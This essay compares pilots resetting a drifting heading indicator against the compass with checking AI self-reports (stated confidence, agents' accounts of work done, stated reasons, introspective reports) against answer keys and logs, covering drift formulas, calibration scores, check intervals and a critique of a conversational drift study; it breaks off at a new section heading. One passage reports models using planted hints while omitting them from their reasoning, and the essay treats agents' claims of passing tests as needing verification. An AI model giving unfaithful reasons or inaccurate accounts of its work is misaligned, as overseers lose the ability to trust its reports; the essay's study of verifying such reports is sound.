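# Checking AI self-reports against an outside reference: the comparison with resetting an aircraft's heading indicator to its compass

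## Why do pilots reset the heading indicator, and what would be the AI equivalent?

A heading indicator, also called a directional gyro, is a cockpit instrument that uses a spinning gyroscope to show which way an aircraft is pointing. Its reading is steady, but it cannot find north, and it drifts from the actual heading during a flight. The magnetic compass does find north but is hard to read in a moving aircraft. Pilots of light aircraft therefore steer by the heading indicator, check it against the compass about every 15 minutes, and turn a knob to reset it if the two readings differ.

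AI systems also make statements about themselves, called self-reports, that people must decide whether to trust. For example, a language model may report that it is 90% sure of an answer, or that it has run all the tests on a piece of code. People can check many self-reports against an outside source, such as an answer key or a log file. They could do this the way pilots use the heading indicator, relying on it for convenience and correcting it at intervals against a compass that has faults of its own. No published work appears to have compared the two practices, so this comparison starts with how the instrument works and what the self-reports are.

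### How a gyro holds a direction

A heading indicator contains a small, heavy wheel, the rotor, which spins at high speed about a horizontal axis. In many light aircraft, an engine-driven pump draws air through the instrument to spin the rotor. Two pivoted frames, called gimbals, hold the rotor so that the aircraft can turn without changing the direction of the rotor's axis. A spinning gyroscope stays in the plane in which it spins, however its mounting moves. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls this principle "rigidity in space" in *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of its handbook for pilots. A compass card linked to the rotor also stays fixed as the aircraft turns around it, and the pilot reads the heading off the card.

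This kind of heading indicator does not sense the Earth's magnetic field. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Instrument flying*, a guide for flight instructors, has students notice while taxiing that they can set the card to any heading, wherever the nose points. The gyro tracks only how far the aircraft has turned since the card was last set, so the setting has to come from another source.

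Pilots put up with this because the compass reads accurately only with the wings level in steady flight. Its card floats in fluid on a pivot and swings whenever the aircraft turns, speeds up or slows down. A pilot trying to roll out of a turn on an exact heading, or to hold a straight line in rough air, would have to steer by a swinging card, whereas the gyro is free of those disturbances.

### Why the reading drifts

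Drift is error that builds up after someone sets the instrument correctly. A heading indicator drifts for several reasons, some more predictable than others.

Friction is the least predictable cause of drift. A gyroscope responds to a sideways force by precession, which means the wheel moves at a point 90° further round in its rotation from where the force acts. Friction in the bearings constantly supplies such a force, so the card creeps away from its set position, and worn, dirty or badly lubricated bearings make this worse. A U.S. Air Force navigation manual also lists rotor imbalance, fluctuating power and acceleration as causes, and gives the total drift for some good compass systems as below 1° an hour.

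The Earth's rotation would shift the reading of even a frictionless gyro. The rotor keeps its direction in space while the ground, and north with it, turns underneath at about 15° an hour. At the poles all of that turning shows up on the card, and at the equator none of it does. For the latitudes between, the Air Force manual gives a simple rule:

drift per hour = 15.04° × sine of the latitude

At 30° north, the sine of the latitude is 0.5, so the drift is about 7.5° an hour. Training material for private pilots often leaves out latitude. *Training and Safety Tip*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), warns that an uncorrected indicator will drift 15° an hour, which is true only at the poles. At 40° north, roughly the latitude of Madrid, the drift is 9.7° an hour, or 2.4° in a quarter of an hour.

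Travel to the east or west changes the drift again. True north lies along the local meridian, and the meridians converge towards the poles, so north at the destination points in a slightly different direction in space from north at the departure airfield. Bristol Groundschool's *ATPL Training Material Sample*, a text for airline pilots in training, gives the size of this effect as the change of longitude times the sine of the mean latitude. Crossing ten degrees of longitude at 50° north therefore shifts the reading by 7.7°. (The Air Force manual's round figure of 1° for every meridian suits polar flying, which is the subject of that chapter.)

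One formula covers the drift from both the Earth's rotation and the aircraft's travel, because flying east is equivalent to turning with the Earth a little faster. In the northern hemisphere, the hourly drift is the sum of 15° and the degrees of longitude covered eastward in the hour, multiplied by the sine of the latitude. For a light aircraft flying at 120 knots along the 40th parallel, the drift is about 11.3° an hour eastbound and 8.0° westbound.

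Because these two effects follow a formula, instrument makers can cancel part of them in advance. An adjustable weight on the gimbal, called the latitude nut, unbalances the gyro slightly to produce a drift that opposes the one caused by the Earth's rotation. The two drifts cancel exactly at only one latitude. A nut set for 30° north leaves about 4° an hour uncorrected at 50° north, and it does not correct the drift caused by friction. Pilots therefore still need the compass to correct the drift that remains.

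The gyro can have faults other than drift. Some indicators "tumble" when pitch or bank exceeds about 55°, and their readings are useless until the pilot resets them. If the pump fails, the rotor slows and the indicator drifts faster. A pilot who knows roughly how much drift to expect can often spot such faults from the size of the corrections. If the indicator needs a 3° correction at one check and 12° at the next, it is probably failing, and resetting it again won't fix it.

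### How the pilot resets it

According to the FAA's *Instrument Flying Handbook* (2012), standard practice is to compare the heading indicator with the compass at least every 15 minutes and reset it as necessary. The pilot first sets it before take-off. In the air, the pilot flies straight and level at a constant speed, because the compass is reliable only under those conditions. If the compass card is still swinging, the pilot uses the average reading. The pilot then pushes the indicator's knob to engage the gimbals, turns it until the indicator's card matches the compass heading, and releases it, which disengages the knob and leaves the gyro free.

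Pilots should not reset the heading indicator during a turn, because they would replace a small error with a large one and then steer by it for the next quarter of an hour. Resetting also doesn't remove the causes of drift. The bearings and the Earth's rotation still affect the gyro, so the indicator starts to drift again as soon as the pilot lets go of the knob.

More expensive installations correct the heading indicator automatically. A magnetic sensor, usually in a wingtip away from the aircraft's electrical fields, sends a signal to a small motor that continually realigns the gyro with magnetic north. The pilot can switch the instrument from this slaved mode to free mode, in which the gyro runs uncorrected and the pilot adjusts the card by hand. A slaving meter shows the difference between the displayed heading and the magnetic heading.

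Even slaved systems take corrections from the compass only in steady flight. According to a copy of an FAA navigators' handbook hosted by the retailer Aircraft Spruce, one typical system cuts off the magnetic signal whenever the aircraft turns at 23° a minute or more, about an eighth of the standard turn rate of 180° a minute. Free mode is useful near the poles, where the compass becomes so unreliable that the Air Force manual tells navigators to disregard it and steer by the gyro alone. Constant correction helps only while the reference is more reliable than the instrument it corrects.

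### Four kinds of AI self-report

A self-report is any statement a system makes about itself. These statements have little else in common, so it helps to sort them by the evidence that could serve as the compass for checking them.

A model may answer a question and give a probability, say 80%, that its answer is correct. The outside reference for that probability is the correct answer, if someone knows it.

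*An account of work done.* A coding agent (a model that carries out tasks by running programs and editing files) reports that it ran the test suite and that every test passed. A person can often tell whether this is true with one look at the logs and files, so of the four cases, this is the most like checking a heading indicator against a compass.

When a model explains why it chose one answer over another, either afterwards or in the reasoning it writes before answering, it can give a plausible reason that had no influence on the choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The researchers could detect the omissions because they had planted the hints themselves, which nobody has done in ordinary use. People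 also misreport their reasons. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

A model may describe its own internal state, for instance by reporting that it is uncertain or that a particular concept is active. Researchers test such reports with concept injection. They add a pattern of activity for a known concept, such as writing in capital letters, to the model's internal activations during an unrelated query, then check whether the model reports anything unusual. In the capitals case, the model could remark on an "overly intense, high-volume concept". According to the survey, however, the overall evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed.

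A reader wants more from a model's report of its reasons or internal states than agreement with the facts. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires a model's account of how it did a task to be both accurate and causal, meaning that the account arises from the process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of a report that is accurate but not causal. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, merely because it was trained to produce that sentence. Similarly, a heading indicator with a dead rotor is right whenever the aircraft happens to point in the direction it displays. Comparing it with the compass at that moment would not reveal the fault, but comparing them again after a turn would.

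A position paper on self-consistency, *Position* (2026), divides the field differently. It sorts model self-descriptions by whether they concern internal mechanisms, behavioural traits, uncertainty, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). That scheme suits researchers who want to train models to describe themselves, but it has no separate category for a model's account of the work it has done, which is probably the self-report that users of AI agents meet most often.

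### What calibrated confidence means

Confidence is the only one of the four kinds with a long-established measure of error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the answers to which it assigns that probability is correct. For example, if a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right.

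A pilot can compare one gyro reading with one compass reading and see the error in degrees. An AI's calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so it can't be checked from just one. An answer given at 80% confidence turns out either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 80% was the wrong number.

The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

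ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on four and gets three right, 70% on another four and gets two right, and 60% on the last two and gets both right. With ten equal-width bins, each confidence level falls in its own bin.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
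|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.22. On average, the stated confidence is 22 percentage points away from the observed accuracy.

The same ten answers show how much the ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all ten in one bin, the average confidence is 76%, the accuracy is 70%, and the ECE is only 0.06, because the model's underconfidence at 60% offsets its overconfidence elsewhere. Ten answers are also far too few to judge calibration. With four answers at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would get at least one wrong about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34), so the first row of the table is not good evidence of overconfidence.

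A low ECE can also mislead. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that where accuracy is high, a model that gives everything the same high confidence can score deceptively well. A model that is right 95 times in 100 and always states 95% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the five mistakes.

For this reason some researchers prefer the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages over all answers. It needs no bins, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual estimate. The ten answers above score 0.232, and a perfect score is 0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Guessing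 blindly among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

The paper also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but its own figures show little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% of answers right, and Claude Opus 4.6 both have a Brier score that rounds to 0.103. The one human tester is a better example. With internet access and a minute for each question, this volunteer got 70.5% right, twelve points fewer than Gemini, but had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the volunteer could only come this close by stating better probabilities.

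### Two senses of "calibrate"

The word "calibrate" has so far meant making probabilities match frequencies. For people who maintain instruments, it means adjusting the device, and the two senses are easy to confuse here. The drone company Auterion distinguishes calibration from a reset in its manual page *Compass calibration vs heading reset*. Compass calibration recomputes the magnetic sensor's correction values, and the change lasts. A heading reset gives the drone's current estimate of its direction a new starting value and changes no calibration. If the error comes back after a reset, Auterion advises calibrating the compass or looking for a magnetic disturbance nearby.

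By that usage, turning the pilot's knob is not calibration. In machine learning, "calibrated" describes a result, so a model can be calibrated even if nobody has adjusted it, or badly calibrated after a lot of adjustment.

Recalibration falls somewhere between resetting an instrument and repairing it. It means fitting a correction that maps a model's stated probabilities to observed frequencies, so that, for example, "90%" becomes 75%. Guo and colleagues found that a correction with a single fitted number, applied after training and without changing the network, was often the most effective method they tried. Like a reset, such a correction changes the reading and leaves the mechanism alone, but it also applies to every later reading. The closest equivalent in the cockpit may be the small card beside the compass on which a technician has written the correction for each heading.

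### Candidate counterparts

Regular resets make sense for AI only if the error in its self-reports drifts over time. An instrument that always reads 10° too high has a fixed bias, which a single permanent correction would fix. Only drift requires another check every 15 minutes. A self-report can therefore be stable and still be wrong. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numerical ratings that models give of their own states, cites earlier work in which aligned models' personality self-reports were stable and human-like but did not match the models' behaviour. That mismatch looks more like a fixed bias than like the drift of a gyro.

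The choice between slaved and free mode plausibly has an AI counterpart too. Software that checks every claim about a test run against the log before a user sees it would be like a slaved system, while a team that audits a sample of claims once a month would be like a pilot resetting a free gyro by hand. The table lists the main pairings as hypotheses.

| In the cockpit | Candidate AI counterpart | Hypothesis to test |
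|---|---|---|
| Gyro: gives a steady reading but cannot find north | The system's self-report, such as its stated confidence | The report is good enough to act on between checks |
| Drift: error that grows after the last setting | A growing gap between report and fact, over a long session or over months of use | The error grows with time or use and is not a fixed bias |
| Compass: finds north, with errors of its own | Answer keys, logs, human markers, or other AI models that mark answers | The reference does not share the system's errors |
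| Reset knob: replaces the reading and leaves the mechanism alone | Replacing a report with the reference's value; for confidence, fitting a new recalibration | The correction still holds when the next check comes |
| Steady flight: the only condition in which to copy the compass | Checking on tasks where the reference is reliable | Such tasks exist, and results on them carry over to harder ones |

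## How often should a drifting estimate be reset, and how far should the reference be trusted?

Resetting the heading indicator every 15 minutes is a compromise. The heading error grows if pilots wait longer, but checking more often takes more of their time and copies the compass's errors onto the indicator more often. The arithmetic is the same for any estimate that drifts, including a model's stated confidence.

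### One flight at 40° north

In the earlier example of a light aircraft flying east at 120 knots along the 40th parallel, the heading indicator drifts 11.3° an hour. The Earth's rotation (rounded to 15° an hour) accounts for 9.6° of this and the aircraft's travel for 1.7°. In 15 minutes the indicator drifts 2.8°, not counting friction.

In the northern hemisphere this drift makes the indicator read too low. A pilot who holds 090° on the indicator will curve gently south and be heading 093° after 15 minutes. In still air the aircraft will then be about 0.7 nautical miles off its line, which hardly matters. But the heading error keeps growing, so the distance off the line grows with the square of the time. After an hour without a reset, the aircraft would be nearly 12 nautical miles off. If the pilot reset the indicator to a perfect compass every 15 minutes, it would be 3 nautical miles off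 after the same hour.

Some pilots also judge the instrument by the size of the correction. A textbook by Trevor Thom, discussed by Skyfox and Kolber (2016) on a flight-training forum, accepts a heading indicator if the correction is no more than 3° in 15 minutes. Skyfox could find no FAA source for the figure. On the flight above, a gyro with perfect bearings would drift 2.8° in that time. On the same flight at 50° north, it would drift 3.5° and fail. The limit is therefore a fair test of the bearings only if the pilot first subtracts the drift that the formula predicts.

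### Subtracting the predictable part

The latitude nut does most of that subtraction mechanically. If the nut is set for 40° north, it cancels the 9.6° an hour and leaves only the 1.7° an hour from the aircraft's travel, which adds up to 0.4° in 15 minutes. But the maintenance crew sets the nut, and the pilot cannot change it in flight, according to Bristol Groundschool.

More elaborate systems let the crew make the correction. *Latitude Correction Control*, a clause in a US military specification, requires a dial marked in latitude from 0° to 90°. Setting the dial one degree wrong near 40° north adds only about 0.2° an hour of drift, so the setting need not be very precise. Another specification, *MIL-S-85018A(AS)*, also requires an adjustment of up to 4.5° an hour for each gyro's own steady drift. With both corrections in place, the remaining drift may not exceed 1° an hour.

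A pilot without such equipment can estimate the steady drift from past corrections. If the last three resets each moved the card up by about 3°, the next one probably will too. Weather forecasters similarly pull the forecast part of the way towards new observations at every cycle, then average these corrections to find out which way the model tends to err. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, works out what that average measures. Applied to a heading, Bach's equations imply that once the corrections have settled, their average equals the drift per interval, even if the compass has a constant error.

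Nobody can subtract the random part of the drift in advance, because it may go either way. Only repeated checks can deal with that.

### The interval that costs least

How often to check depends on how much harm an error does and how much of a burden each check is. Suppose the harm from an error is proportional to its square, so being 4° off for a minute is four times as bad as being 2° off for a minute. Suppose also that each check imposes a burden c, measured in the same units as the harm.

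Start with a steady drift of d degrees an hour and a perfect reference. At a time t after the last reset the error is dt, and its square is d²t². Added up over an interval T, the squares come to d²T³/3. Including one check and dividing by T gives the average cost per hour:

d²T²/3 + c/T

The first term rises with the interval and the second falls. Their sum is smallest where the two effects balance, at 2d²T/3 = c/T², which gives

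T³ = 3c/(2d²)

Random drift leads to a different formula. Friction that pushes the card now one way and now the other produces something like a random walk, in which the expected squared error grows in proportion to time, as s²t. The average cost per hour is then s²T/2 + c/T, and the best interval is

T = √(2c/s²)

In *Optimization of Calibraion Interval and Adjustment Limit of Mesurement Device*, Shirono, Tanaka and colleagues (2012) derive the same square root for measuring devices whose error wanders at random.

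The first formula gives the 15-minute rule for a drift of 11.3° an hour if one check does about as much harm as flying for a minute with a 9° error. That seems reasonable for a moment's distraction. If a latitude nut cuts the drift to 1.7° an hour and a check does the same harm, the best interval rises to about 53 minutes. If the drift is instead a random walk that typically reaches 3° after an hour, the best interval is about 33 minutes.

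Nobody knows c exactly, but an approximate interval works fairly well. For a random walk, checking twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the total loss by only 25%. For a steady drift, checking twice as often raises it by 42% and checking half as often raises it by 67%, so someone unsure of the right interval should err towards the shorter one.

In the model that Shirono and colleagues use, an imperfect reference raises the cost but doesn't change the best interval between checks. They take an example from a quality-engineering handbook, in which a check costs $1.50 and an adjustment costs $12. The cheapest plan is to check every 292 units and adjust only if the error exceeds 2.9 micrometres. If the reference has a typical error of 0.2 micrometres, both numbers stay the same and the cost per unit rises from $0.0344 to $0.0346.

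The example also shows the benefit of checking without always adjusting. Under the square-root formula, a factory that adjusted after every check would minimize its cost by checking every 605 units, but it would still spend about $0.0446 per unit, 30% more than under the cheapest plan. *Why and When Should One Calibrate a Measurement System* (Kacker, 2008) likewise recommends regular checks over recalibrating at a conventional interval. The distinction hardly matters for a pilot, since turning the knob takes a second. It matters more for AI, where putting a new correction into service may take more work than marking a batch of answers.

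Varying the time between checks can work better than a fixed timetable. *Optimal Sampling under Cost for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process* (Yavaşcan, Çıtır and Uysal, 2024) studies a sensor that tracks a randomly wandering quantity, with separate penalties for taking a measurement and for sending it over a channel with delays. In its scheme, the wait before the next measurement depends on what the last one showed. In simulations, this gave smaller errors than measuring at fixed intervals, especially when the delays varied a lot. Pilots can do the same informally by checking again after five minutes if the last correction was unusually large, though between checks they can only go by the time elapsed.

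### Overwriting or weighing

Turning the knob until the card matches the compass means trusting the compass completely and discarding the gyro's reading. If both instruments have errors, a weighted average of their readings is better.

The scalar Kalman filter is the standard way to choose the weight. Rudolf Kalman published the general method in 1960, and Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, explain it for beginners. For a single quantity such as a heading, the correction is

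new estimate = old estimate + K × (reference − old estimate)

With K = 1 the reference overwrites the estimate, and with K = 0 it has no effect. Let P be the variance of the estimate's error (the square of its standard deviation) and R the variance of the reference's error. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the result is (1 − K)²P + K²R, and the value of K that makes this smallest is

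K = P/(P + R)

Suppose the gyro's error has a standard deviation of 3° and the compass's error has one of 2°. Then P is 9, R is 4 and K is 9/13, or 0.69. If the gyro shows 090° and the compass shows 094°, the pilot should set the card to about 093°. The error in that setting has a standard deviation of 1.7°, compared with 2° if the pilot copies the compass and 3° if the pilot leaves the gyro alone.

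An improvement from 2° to 1.7° is hardly worth mental arithmetic in a cockpit. The improvement is larger when corrections are frequent and the estimate drifts little between them. Suppose random drift adds only 1° of standard deviation between checks. After several rounds, K settles at 0.39, and the error just after each correction has a standard deviation of about 1.25°. This is lower than the 2° from overwriting because the filter in effect averages many compass readings, while a pilot who overwrites uses only the latest one.

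The filter needs good values for P and R, and P is much harder to get. Welch and Bishop note that people can usually measure R, the reference's noise, beforehand by taking some test readings, but that they generally cannot directly observe P, how much the underlying process wanders. R may also change between readings. In Welch and Bishop's tracking system, which sights beacons in ceiling panels, nearby beacons give less noisy measurements than distant ones.

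Slaved gyros have a version of this weighting built in. Under *MIL-S-85018A(AS)*, the system must turn the heading towards the magnetic reference at 1.5° a minute for each degree of disagreement, up to about 2.5° a minute. A brief swing of the magnetic sensor therefore hardly moves the card, while a lasting one-degree disagreement mostly disappears within a minute or two. Cutting off this correction during turns amounts to setting K to zero while the reference is unreliable.

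If nobody has subtracted the steady drift, weighting leaves a lasting error. With 2.8° of drift per interval and K at 0.69, each correction removes only part of the error, and the rest carries over to the next interval. By Bach's equations, the card eventually settles at 4.1° off just before each correction and 1.3° off just after. Overwriting would not carry this error over, so weighting is better only for random drift.

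### What happens when the compass is biased

Real compasses have fixed biases as well as the random noise considered so far, because the aircraft's metal and wiring bend the magnetic field around them. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Performing Aircraft Magnetic Compass Calibration* (2017) tells mechanics to replace a compass if they cannot bring its errors within 10°. In its sample worksheet, the compass reads 3° too low on north and 4° too high on 120°. Averaging several readings on one heading would not reduce these errors, because they are the same each time.

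Corrections pass a constant bias on to the estimate in full. If the compass always reads B degrees too high and any steady drift has been subtracted, the average error of the card after each correction is

new error = (1 − K) × old error + K × B

For any K above zero, the error eventually settles at B, and trusting the reference less only makes it get there more slowly. With a bias of 10° and K at 0.69, a card that starts out exactly right is 6.9° off after one correction, 9.1° after two and 9.7° after three. With K at 0.1, the error takes 22 corrections to reach nine-tenths of the bias, which is five and a half hours of flying at one correction every 15 minutes.

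The corrections don't reveal the compass's bias. Once the card has absorbed that bias, it and the compass are wrong together, and each correction shows only the drift since the last one. This is the drawback of the convenient result about averages. In the more general systems that Bach analyses, however, the average correction reflects both the reference's bias and the model's own, but the average alone isn't enough to separate them.

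The filter's calculated uncertainty doesn't reveal a constant error either, because P and R describe only random scatter. In the example above, the filter would still calculate a standard deviation of 1.7° for a heading that was 10° wrong. USAFA ECE's *Scalar Kalman Filter*, a teaching exercise about tracking a train, shows a related failure in which the filter uses the wrong speed for the train and its confidence bounds stay narrow while the true error lies outside them.

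A bad enough reference makes resetting harmful. A compass with a bias of 10° and noise of 2° has a typical error of √(10² + 2²), or 10.2°. On the flight at 40° north, the gyro takes about 54 minutes to drift that far, so resetting to this compass makes the heading worse during the first 54 minutes after the heading indicator was last correct. The table gives this break-even time for three compasses, leaving out friction and assuming the pilot ignores the compass's correction card.

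| Compass bias | Typical compass error, with 2° of noise | Break-even at 11.3° an hour | Break-even at 1.7° an hour (nut set for 40° north) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0° | 11 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 4° | 4.5° | 24 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 10° | 10.2° | 54 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes |

With an unbiased compass, the usual 15-minute interval is just past the break-even point, so it is about right. With a 4° bias, like the worst error on the FAA's sample worksheet, a reset after 15 minutes does more harm than good. The last column shows that a gyro that drifts more slowly needs a more accurate compass, because a reset that helps a fast-drifting instrument can make a slow-drifting one less accurate.

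However, the break-even time describes only the moment of the reset. The error afterwards depends on the direction of the bias. On this flight, a card set 10° too high would drift back towards the right heading and briefly be correct after about 53 minutes, while one set 10° too low would be 21° off within the hour.

### When a reset is the wrong repair

A pilot cannot fix a biased compass by resetting the gyro. The FAA's remedy is a "compass swing". A mechanic points the aircraft in known directions and adjusts small magnets next to the compass to minimize its errors, then records the remaining errors on the correction card, sometimes with separate figures for radios on and off. Owners should have this done at the intervals the manufacturer recommends, and also after major servicing, a change of a major component, or a move to a very different latitude.

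The swing needs a reference better than the compass, such as a surveyed pattern on the ground. If the mechanic swings the compass in the air against a satellite or inertial system, the FAA wants the variation of that system known to within 0.2°. The procedure also allows a gyro as the reference. The mechanic can align the gyro with north once and then use it to find the other headings, 30° apart, because a gyro measures turns accurately over the few minutes the job takes.

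Drone operators have to choose between the two repairs more often. Auterion recommends a heading reset when someone has switched the drone on facing a new direction and the compass is known to be good. It recommends calibrating the compass when someone has moved wiring or a payload near the sensor, or when the heading is persistently wrong. An error that comes back after a reset points to the sensor, because software that keeps correcting the heading towards a biased compass will pull even a perfectly set heading back to the wrong value.

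According to VectorNav, a maker of navigation sensors, calibration can remove the effect of magnetic objects that are fixed to the vehicle and do not change, but not the effect of a passing car or of a motor whose magnetic field varies with its speed. Calibrating next to a parked truck builds the truck's influence into every later reading.

A pilot suspects a gyro that needs larger corrections than its known drift can explain. Similarly, a team that corrects a model's stated confidence could track how quickly the error returns. If it returns within days, another correction is unlikely to help, and the team should check how it marks the answers and whether the questions have changed.

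### How many answers make a check?

The sample of marked answers that a team uses to check a model's confidence has an error of its own, even if every mark is right. For n independent answers and a true accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for 50 answers and 2 points for 400. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on a certain type of question and was right 80% of the time at launch. The team thinks its accuracy may have moved since, typically by about 3 points in either direction. This drift corresponds to the gyro's 3°, and the standard error of the sample corresponds to the compass noise.

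| Answers marked | Standard error of the sample, which is also the error after overwriting | K | Error after weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.22 | 2.7 points |
| 178 | 3.0 points | 0.50 | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 0.69 | 1.7 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 0.90 | 0.9 points |

With 400 answers, the numbers are the same as in the cockpit example. With 50, overwriting nearly doubles the error the team set out to correct, and the weighted correction barely improves on doing nothing. Overwriting helps only if the sample has more than about 178 answers. The team would need about 1,400 answers to detect a real fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five, using the conventional 5% significance test.

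These figures are for a single level of confidence. If the team spreads 400 answers evenly over ten levels and corrects each level separately, each correction rests on 40 answers and has a standard error of about 6 points at 80% accuracy. A correction with a single fitted number uses the whole sample, which is one reason to prefer it. The answers must also be independent. Asking 100 questions four times each gives less information than asking 400 different questions, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

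Sample size also affects the best interval between checks. A pilot cannot buy a more accurate compass reading by paying more for it, but a team can buy a more accurate check by marking more answers. If each answer costs an amount a and the team overwrites its old estimate at every check, the average cost per unit of time is

p(1 − p)/n + s²T/2 + an/T

The three terms are the sampling error, the random drift between checks and the cost of marking. When n and T are chosen together to minimize the total, the next check is due once drift has added twice the variance of the sample, whatever each answer costs to mark. If accuracy wanders by about 3 points in a month, a team that marks 400 answers at a time should do so a little more than once a month. If marking is so expensive that the best sample size is 50 answers, the team should check only about every seven months. If it refitted the confidence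 every week on 50 new answers, the changes would mostly reflect sampling error.

A larger sample doesn't reduce the error from a biased marker. With 10,000 answers the standard error falls to 0.4 points, but if the marker's mistakes raise the measured accuracy by 5 points, overwriting the model's stated confidence with that measurement makes it 5 points too high.

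## Do AI systems' reports about themselves drift?

Unlike a heading indicator's bearings, which wear out, a language model's weights stay the same from one use to the next, so it processes a question the same way on its hundredth day in service as on its first. Most systems generate their words partly at random, so the confidence they state varies from run to run, but this variation does not build up. If someone asks the same question in a thousand separate conversations, the last answer will be no further off on average than the first.

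Any drift must therefore come from something other than wear. In a long conversation or task, each reply becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so an early mistake can affect later replies. Users may start asking about subjects on which the model is worse calibrated. The company may replace the model with a new version. People call all of these drift, and sometimes apply the word to a fixed bias, which doesn't grow. Each needs a check at a different time.

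### Neutral follow-up questions

A simple test for drift within a conversation is to keep asking a model about its own answer without telling it anything new. Harshavardhan (2026) ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*. Harshavardhan predicted that the models' confidence would rise, because a model that rereads its own confident answer might treat the repetition as evidence.

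In the multi-turn condition, each model answered 15 questions: five factual, five technical and five open-ended ones that called for interpretation or judgement. After answering each question, the model received four follow-ups, such as a request for more detail or a step-by-step explanation, for a total of five turns. In a control condition, the models answered each question five times in separate conversations, with no record of the earlier attempts. In a third condition, used as a baseline, they answered each question once.

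Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points between the first turn and the fifth, contrary to the prediction that confidence would rise. Gemini's rose by 0.1 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.7, but neither change was statistically significant. Almost all of Claude's fall came from the five open-ended questions, on which its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, the average change was zero for all three models.

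Claude's fall in confidence is the study's best evidence of drift. In separate conversations its confidence changed by only 0.004, so the growing text of the conversation probably had an effect. Still, the result comes from five questions and one model out of three. Even if none of the three models drifted, testing each at the 5% significance level would give a 14% chance that at least one appeared to drift.

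The calibration errors are harder to believe. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) at each turn, or at each repetition in the control condition.

| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one conversation | .352 | .115 | .344 | .076 | .320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, separate conversations | .292 | .055 | .059 | .095 | .112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one conversation | .331 | .199 | .332 | .066 | .333 |
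| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate conversations | .327 | .005 | .006 | .006 | .005 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | .355 | .196 | .484 | .059 | .629 |
| GPT-5.2, separate conversations | .354 | .123 | .077 | .084 | .144 |

In all three models, the error is high at turns 1, 3 and 5 and low at turns 2 and 4. GPT-5.2's error rose from .355 at the first turn to .629 at the last, which looks like severe drift if only those two turns are compared, but it was only .059 at turn 4. A drifting gyro's error doesn't alternate like this. Because the models come from three different companies, the test itself probably causes the shared pattern.

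The separate conversations give a stronger reason for doubt. Gemini's error fell from .327 to .005 at the second repetition and stayed there. Harshavardhan calls this a natural improvement in calibration that long conversations suppress. But a model cannot learn from a conversation it has no record of, so apart from chance, the error should have been the same all five times.

If a model states nearly 100% confidence on 15 questions, the ECE is about .333 when the marker fails five of the answers and close to zero when it passes all 15. Five is also the number of open-ended questions, which by design have no single correct answer. Most likely, the scoring of those questions changed from one reading to the next. According to the paper itself, the swings and the sudden drop occur mainly on open-ended questions, where marking answers simply right or wrong may be unreliable.

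The rise in GPT-5.2's error probably comes from the marks too. Its average confidence moved by less than one point, so the .274 increase in ECE means the marker failed roughly four more answers out of 15 at turn 5 than at turn 1. Some of those failures may not be mistakes. When asked whether there is anything important to add, a model need not repeat its original answer, and a marker looking for that answer could fail the reply.

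Two other details weaken the case. Claude's ECE fell by .032 between the first and last turns, the same amount as its confidence, so by this measure the supposed drift made Claude slightly better calibrated. Also, the method, as the paper describes it, measures confidence only once per conversation, with a follow-up prompt at a random position, but a drift score needs readings at both the start and the end.

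With 15 answers, the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 10 percentage points, so the study could have detected only a very large drift, even if every answer had been marked correctly. It does not show whether calibration worsens in an ordinary long conversation. At most, it suggests that one model becomes less sure of its opinions when someone keeps asking it to elaborate.

Harshavardhan recommends starting a fresh context from time to time. Unlike the pilot's reset, this needs no compass, because clearing the conversation returns the model exactly to its starting state. However, it removes only the error that the conversation added, so any bias the model started with remains.

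### When the user argues back

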